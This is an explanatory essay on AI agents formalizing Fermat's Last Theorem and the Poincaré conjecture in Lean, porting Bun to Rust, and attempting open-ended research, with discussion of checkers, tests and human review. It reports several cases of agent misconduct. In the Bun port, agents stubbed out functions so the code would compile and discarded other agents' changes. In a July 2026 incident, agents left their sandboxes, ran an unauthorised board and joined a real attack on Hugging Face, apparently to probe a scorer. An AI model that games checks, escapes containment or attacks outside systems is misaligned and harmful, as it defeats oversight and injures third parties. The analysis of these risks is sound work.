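That evening, about an hour and a half before the end of the run, an agent objected to another lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer had assumed that two functions must be equal if they agree after both are multiplied by a number r. This can fail. On a six-hour clock, for example, x and x + 3 are different functions, but they agree after doubling because 2 × 3 = 6, which counts as 0. In the lemma, one function could likewise be a shifted copy of the other. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

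These examples show that a second review can catch what the first one missed, even when both reviewers are copies of the same model. The overall reliability of the reviews is unclear because Anthropic doesn't report how many false statements the reviewers caught or missed, and Claude chose most of the published excerpts.

The final theorem did not depend on these reviews being correct. An agent could waste hours on a false lemma, but the kernel would not accept a proof of it. Faulty definitions could not have weakened the theorem either, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. If the agents had defined "modular" too loosely, they could more easily have proved that the Frey curve is modular, but they could not have derived the contradiction from such a weak property.

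The intermediate results do not have this protection. Anyone who wants to use the agents' version of Ribet's theorem in another project has to read its statement and all the definitions behind it. According to Claude's assessment of the proof, written about two weeks after the run, the project's documentation warns against citing any of these results as a formalization of the general theorem.

### Why "proved" on the platform was not enough

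The platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved after checking each card separately, compiling each proof against placeholders for the card's children. At that point, no single Lean program contained the whole argument. An axiom audit on the platform could not have passed, because every placeholder ends in `sorry`.

That evening, a team member asked in the group's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent replied that it was proved on Prove2Me but that an independent recheck was still pending. The recheck would download the whole tree and compile it again outside the platform. It would confirm that every proof matched its card and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and its declared children. It would also look for circular arguments, in which two theorems are each proved from the other, because both files would compile even though neither theorem had been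 proved.

Anthropic describes four checks. The morning after the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source. The next day, it built everything as a single Lean project, with the actual proofs replacing the placeholders. This build fails if any `sorry` remains or if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond the three standard ones. It also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one the agents proved.

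The team then ran Comparator on the released files, with a reference statement that imports only Mathlib. Comparator confirmed that the statements matched and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. The independent kernel nanoda, which the team had modified to run faster, also accepted every declaration. Anthropic has published the changes and says they do not affect the rules nanoda applies.

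The last two checks mattered because of the kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the weeks around the run. Anthropic ran all four checks itself, but others can repeat them because the code is public in its *fermats-last-theorem* repository.

### The price of working separately

Prove2Me let dozens of agents work in parallel because none had to wait for another's code. But an agent could import only what others had posted as cards, and most lemmas were inside individual proof files, so two agents that needed the same small fact often both proved it.

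According to Claude's assessment, which Anthropic published with the timeline, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines in these files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

The code is also fragile. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. Every proof file starts with a generated preamble of settings meant to protect it from changes elsewhere, and these preambles make up 31% of the code by size. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gibibytes of memory.

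These figures come from an AI model's assessment of its own work, but they are unflattering, and anyone with a large enough computer can check them. In at least one independent measurement, Buzzard counted 13.4 million lines, according to The Next Web, which is close to the 13.5 million in Claude's assessment.

Claude also listed the reasons Mathlib would not accept the code. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, the main theorems are too narrow, and the published files have no comments. Anthropic had removed the agents' notes because they mixed mathematics with project management. Claude suggested people could use the files as a reference when writing their own versions for Mathlib.

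Much of the duplication looks avoidable. A program could find identical lemmas and move them to a shared file, though more proofs would then depend on that file. Making the theorems general enough for other uses would be harder, because somebody would have to decide which general version is worth having and then prove it.

### Buzzard's response

Buzzard was at a music festival with poor reception when he got a stranger's email about a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He dismissed the sender as a crank.

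The Next Web reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it. To look for signs of cheating, he also asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, because the known attacks on Lean's kernel require a program that runs during the build. It found about 100 lines, which only defined a convenient tactic. He concluded that the agents that wrote the proof were extremely unlikely to have finished it by exploiting a bug, especially since the code clearly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

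In his 4 September post on the Xena blog, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on completing a well-known list of 100 formalization challenges, of which only Fermat's Last Theorem had remained after about 20 years. But he thought the result added essentially nothing to mathematics. In a passage that ajs1998 quotes, he wrote that he had already been 99.9% sure that the original proof was correct, and that the formalization simply followed the early literature.

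He was much more impressed that the agents had formalized thousands of pages of literature in eleven days. He expected that mathematicians would soon be able to formalize new research as they wrote it. He told Anthropic that this could reduce referees' work, expose errors in published papers and make AI-written mathematics easier to check.

Buzzard also told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations were now robust enough to build on. This is true in the sense that the agents' later proofs rest on many layers of their earlier ones. But an upgrade that forces changes in a quarter of the files would seriously burden another project that depends on them. The released repository is not meant for other projects to build on, since Anthropic does not maintain it or accept contributions.

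His own project continues, although the agents went further than the reduction he had promised. He is still adding definitions to Mathlib. He had also promised an interactive document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic, which did not formalize that proof, will write one.

Buzzard received £1 million for five years and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. The Next Web calculates that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic could have spent less, because it doesn't pay its own list price, or more, because the estimate leaves out the text the agents read and perhaps the failed attempts.

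On 9 September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that the formalization had attracted little attention, and that people no longer needed to write Lean code because AI could generate it.

### The Poincaré conjecture, with more human direction

A team based mainly at Peking University soon formalized another famous theorem, the Poincaré conjecture, with much more involvement from mathematicians. The conjecture concerns three-dimensional spaces that are finite in extent and have no edge. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space is a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending. Grigori Perelman proved this in 2002 and 2003 using Ricci flow, which gradually evens out the curvature of a space. Mathlib lacked much of the geometry that his proof requires.

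*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts. In May, three AI engineers and a group of mathematicians began to formalize background material from textbooks. They produced about 500,000 lines, but progress was slow and the code was disappointing. The tasks were often as broad as a whole chapter, so it was hard to tell when one was finished or why it had stalled. People also reviewed the code only after the agents had written it, too late to influence the work.

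In September, the team started again with about 90 milestones taken from John Morgan and Gang Tian's detailed account of the proof. Each milestone had a Lean statement and the necessary definitions. Mathematicians reviewed these before or during the work on the proofs, and agents were not allowed to change them. A program merged any contribution that compiled. The team finished the main part of the work in just over two weeks.

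Besides approving statements, the mathematicians corrected them and helped agents that were stuck. One milestone compared two loops that were supposed to be the edges of a ring-shaped surface. The draft relied on both loops winding the same number of times around a circle, but that does not guarantee that such a surface exists. Reviewers added the surface as an explicit assumption, which later steps then had to justify. In another case, agents were stuck because the theorem they were trying to apply covered only complete spaces, and they had only part of one. A mathematician identified the missing argument and pointed them to sources for it.

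| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Poincaré conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the intermediate statements | Claude agents | Mostly GPT-6 Astra, following a plan by mathematicians |
| Who reviewed them | Other Claude agents | Mathematicians, with help from AI models |
| Main phase | 11 days | Slightly more than two weeks |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 2.8 million |
| Reported resources | Six billion output tokens | About $25,000 for subscriptions and servers |

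Zhang and colleagues credit much of their speed to the milestones. The months of preparation also helped, and the AI models available in September were probably better than those in May. The Fermat run shows that agents can finish a proof of this size without milestones reviewed by people, but it started from more existing material. Zhang and colleagues also note that Anthropic's account gives less detail about how people and AI divided the work. It is therefore unclear from these two projects how much human direction such a proof needs.

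The final checks were nearly the same as in the Fermat run. The Poincaré team also wrote its target statements using only Mathlib and ran both Comparator and nanoda. Again, the final theorem could be trusted without the reviews of intermediate statements, which kept the agents working on useful lemmas and should make the code easier to reuse.

About 48% of the code, by GPT-6 Astra's estimate, develops background theory that other projects might need. One standard fact, which Morgan and Tian mention in a footnote, took about 650,000 lines, including its supporting theory. The team plans to remove duplication and turn the code into a library of geometric analysis, parts of which might go to Tau Ceti.

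Another group, which includes the Ricci flow specialist Bennett Chow, has announced its own formalization of the Poincaré conjecture. Zhang and colleagues adapted some of that group's earlier code, but the two projects set up Ricci flow differently in Lean. Anyone who wants to combine them will have to choose one version or prove that the two agree.

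## Which lessons carry over to work without a proof checker

The Lean projects could ignore who wrote a proof because four conditions held, at least approximately:

- People agreed on the formal statement before anyone proved it.
- Checking cost far less than production. Claude agents took eleven days to write the Fermat proof, and a large computer can compile it in under six hours without anyone reading it.
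- Finished parts fitted together without hidden interactions, because Lean uses only a lemma's statement.
- A rejected proof did no harm beyond the time spent on it.

Where one of these conditions fails, people have to go back to judging the work, or its author, in some other way.

### Programs with proofs

Verified software comes closest to formal mathematics. Its authors write a program together with a proof that the program does what a specification requires. Lean can serve for both. Suppose an organiser wants a function, `mySort`, that sorts lists of natural numbers. The specification could consist of two theorems:

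```lean
theorem in_order (l : List ℕ) : (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem same_items (l : List ℕ) : (mySort l).Perm l
```

The theorem `in_order` requires the function's result to be in ascending order, and `same_items` requires it to contain the same numbers as the original list, each the same number of times. If the kernel accepts proofs of both, the organiser can accept the function from anyone. If the organiser had asked only for `in_order`, a function that always returns the empty list would have passed. Neither theorem limits how long the function takes or how much memory it uses.

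Larger programs need much longer specifications. A proof about a digital signature scheme such as XMSS needs its own description of the data, the algorithm and what an attacker can do. This is probably why Yanahama and Sannai's tool let readers skip a much smaller share of the XMSS project than of the prime number theorem project.

An AI system that helps write the specification can also weaken it, for example by adding unreasonably strong assumptions like those in Srinivas's trial of GPT-5.2. In verified software, such an assumption could mean that a proof of correctness covers only inputs that never occur. Whoever wants the program therefore has to write the specification or read it carefully.

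A proof in Lean is about the program as Lean defines it, while the computer runs a compiled version. Trail of Bits exploited a text function that gave different results in the two versions. Verified software is still as easy to check as formal mathematics, but people have to specify more and trust more components.

### Tests in place of proofs

Most software has tests instead of proofs. A test runs part of the program on an example and compares the result with the expected one, so a collection of tests is a partial specification. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that used a very large collection of tests as its main check. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wrote it in the language Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. The compiler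 for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in eleven days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not independent.

Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. The agents did not have to write the specification, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the new version pass. He also checked by hand that the tests were running.

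Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning. Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that don't do the work. A stub resembles Lean's `sorry`, but Rust has no equivalent of Lean's axiom listing, which would reveal every stub behind a finished program. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the stubs stopped within hours. The agents also shared copies of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents'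 unsaved changes, so he banned those commands. On Prove2Me, agents can't interfere with each other this way because every statement has its own card.

On 14 May, after all tests passed on all six platforms, Sumner merged more than a million lines. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy.

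By July, people had found 19 regressions, which are faults in features that used to work. One involved an assertion, a line that checks a condition while the program runs. In the Zig code, the condition included a command that made Bun's development server track a file. Zig runs such a command in every version of the program. Rust removes this kind of assertion, including any command inside it, from the version that users get. As a result, some web projects no longer updated correctly when a developer changed a file. The two lines of code look almost the same, and the Rust line worked in the developers' own version. A test could have caught the fault only if someone had thought to test that feature in the version for users.

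Sumner says the team has fixed all 19 regressions and that the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. The port is good evidence that tests can support a very large AI-written change, but it was an unusually favourable case. Unlike a team writing a new program, the agents had an old one that defined the correct behaviour in nearly every situation, and they could consult its code whenever a test failed.

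Tests can also reject correct work. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI systems repair real software faults, and tests determine whether each repair counts. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems in February 2026 and found flawed tests in at least 82 of them (59.4%). A flawed test might require an error message with exact wording that wasn't in the task description. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Lean's kernel, by contrast, accepts any valid proof of the statement, however unusual.

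### When people still have to review the code

Tests rarely settle whether a change is worth having or easy to maintain, so most companies also have a colleague review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

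The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of 46%. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, and developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

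The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review became rarer and more superficial.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

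The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure would not reveal undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain. Mathlib's maintainers responded to a similar surge by keeping human review and letting the queue grow, whereas the company kept its queue under control by letting more code through without human review. Neither approach greatly reduced the effort that human review takes.

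The extra code also has only a modest effect on finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had not adopted it but had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The tools ranged from code completion to agents that work alone. By their estimate, adopting all of them multiplied the lines of code a developer wrote by about 17 and the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 2.8. The number of releases (packaged versions published for users) grew by only 30%.

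Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at these stages, so even unlimited code would increase output by a limited amount. The model fits the data, but they did not measure how long reviewers took. If developers put more changes into each release, that would produce a similar pattern without any shortage of reviewers.

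Demirer and colleagues' data on app marketplaces avoid this second problem. The number of new apps rose clearly in three of the four marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. They cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

### Open-ended research

A research question often has no specification, because researchers have to work out what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two such questions. Each came from an unpublished paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting data that differ too much from what a model was built to handle.

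The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, as if reviewing for the conference. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults on rented machines and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

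The agents showed much poorer judgement about the research. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents also exceeded the conference's page limit, although their instructions stated it and a simple script could have checked the length.

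Each agent had a second agent review its drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later raised. The writing agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. When Lean rejects a proof, the author can keep changing it until Lean accepts it, and the result will be a valid proof, but when a reviewer objects that an experiment is poorly designed, the author still has to decide what a better one would be. Kirgis and colleagues also could not tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything, because both papers were poor.

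Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Still, two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written them, and companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. The graders had spent months on the same questions, so this kind of checking would be hard to repeat for thousands of papers.

AI reviewers could take over some of the grading. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Points raised only by AI reviewers were correct 81.8% of the time. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated each other's criticisms more often (20.9%) than human reviewers did (3.4%). Adding another AI reviewer therefore helps less than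 adding an independent one would, much as lean4lean gave no protection against a bug it shared with the official kernel.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents broad topics in optimization and physical science, and within weeks the agents had produced enough notes, drafts and proofs to take the two of them months to review. Lean had checked some of the proofs, but it cannot establish whether a result is new or useful. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output.

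### Trusting the output without trusting the system

If a reliable program can check an AI system's output, people don't need to trust the system as much. Even a dishonest system can then be useful, because people use only the output that passes the check. Chen and colleagues rely on this argument when they let agents on Prove2Me add unreviewed lemmas, and Buzzard relied on it when he asked for a Lean version of the AI-generated solution to Grothendieck's question.

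Even in mathematics, a proof checker does not make acceptance immediate. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. According to the proof, the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page account later that month and also had to establish whether the Lean statement matched the claim.

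The argument is weaker for software because a program, unlike a proof, runs after people accept it. A program could pass every test and still contain a backdoor, unless the specification excludes this. Bun's tests could not rule out a backdoor. After the port, the team ran eleven rounds of security review with another Anthropic tool.

A check on the output also cannot prevent harm that a system does while producing it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. Agents got onto the internet through a service they could reach from their sandboxes, and set up an unauthorised message board. According to investigators, about 1,200 agents used the board, and some 700 of them joined a real attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August report on the attack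 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. A perfect checker for their final answers would not have stopped them, and agents trying to satisfy a checker may have a reason to investigate it.

The accidents in the Bun port were less serious. Some tests filled the disk or started thousands of processes, and Sumner found that asking the agents to be careful was not enough. He used the operating system to limit how much memory and processor time the tests could take, but the machine still crashed several times.

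Gusev and Bernal Neira treat trusting agents' results and controlling the agents as separate problems. Comparator needs to contain a submission only while building the proof, and the build needs very little access to the rest of the computer. The agents that write proofs need much more access. On Prove2Me, they run commands on the contributor's computer and use the internet to search for statements and submit proofs. The platform can accept a proof without trusting the agent that wrote it, but the contributor still has to trust that agent or restrict what it can do.
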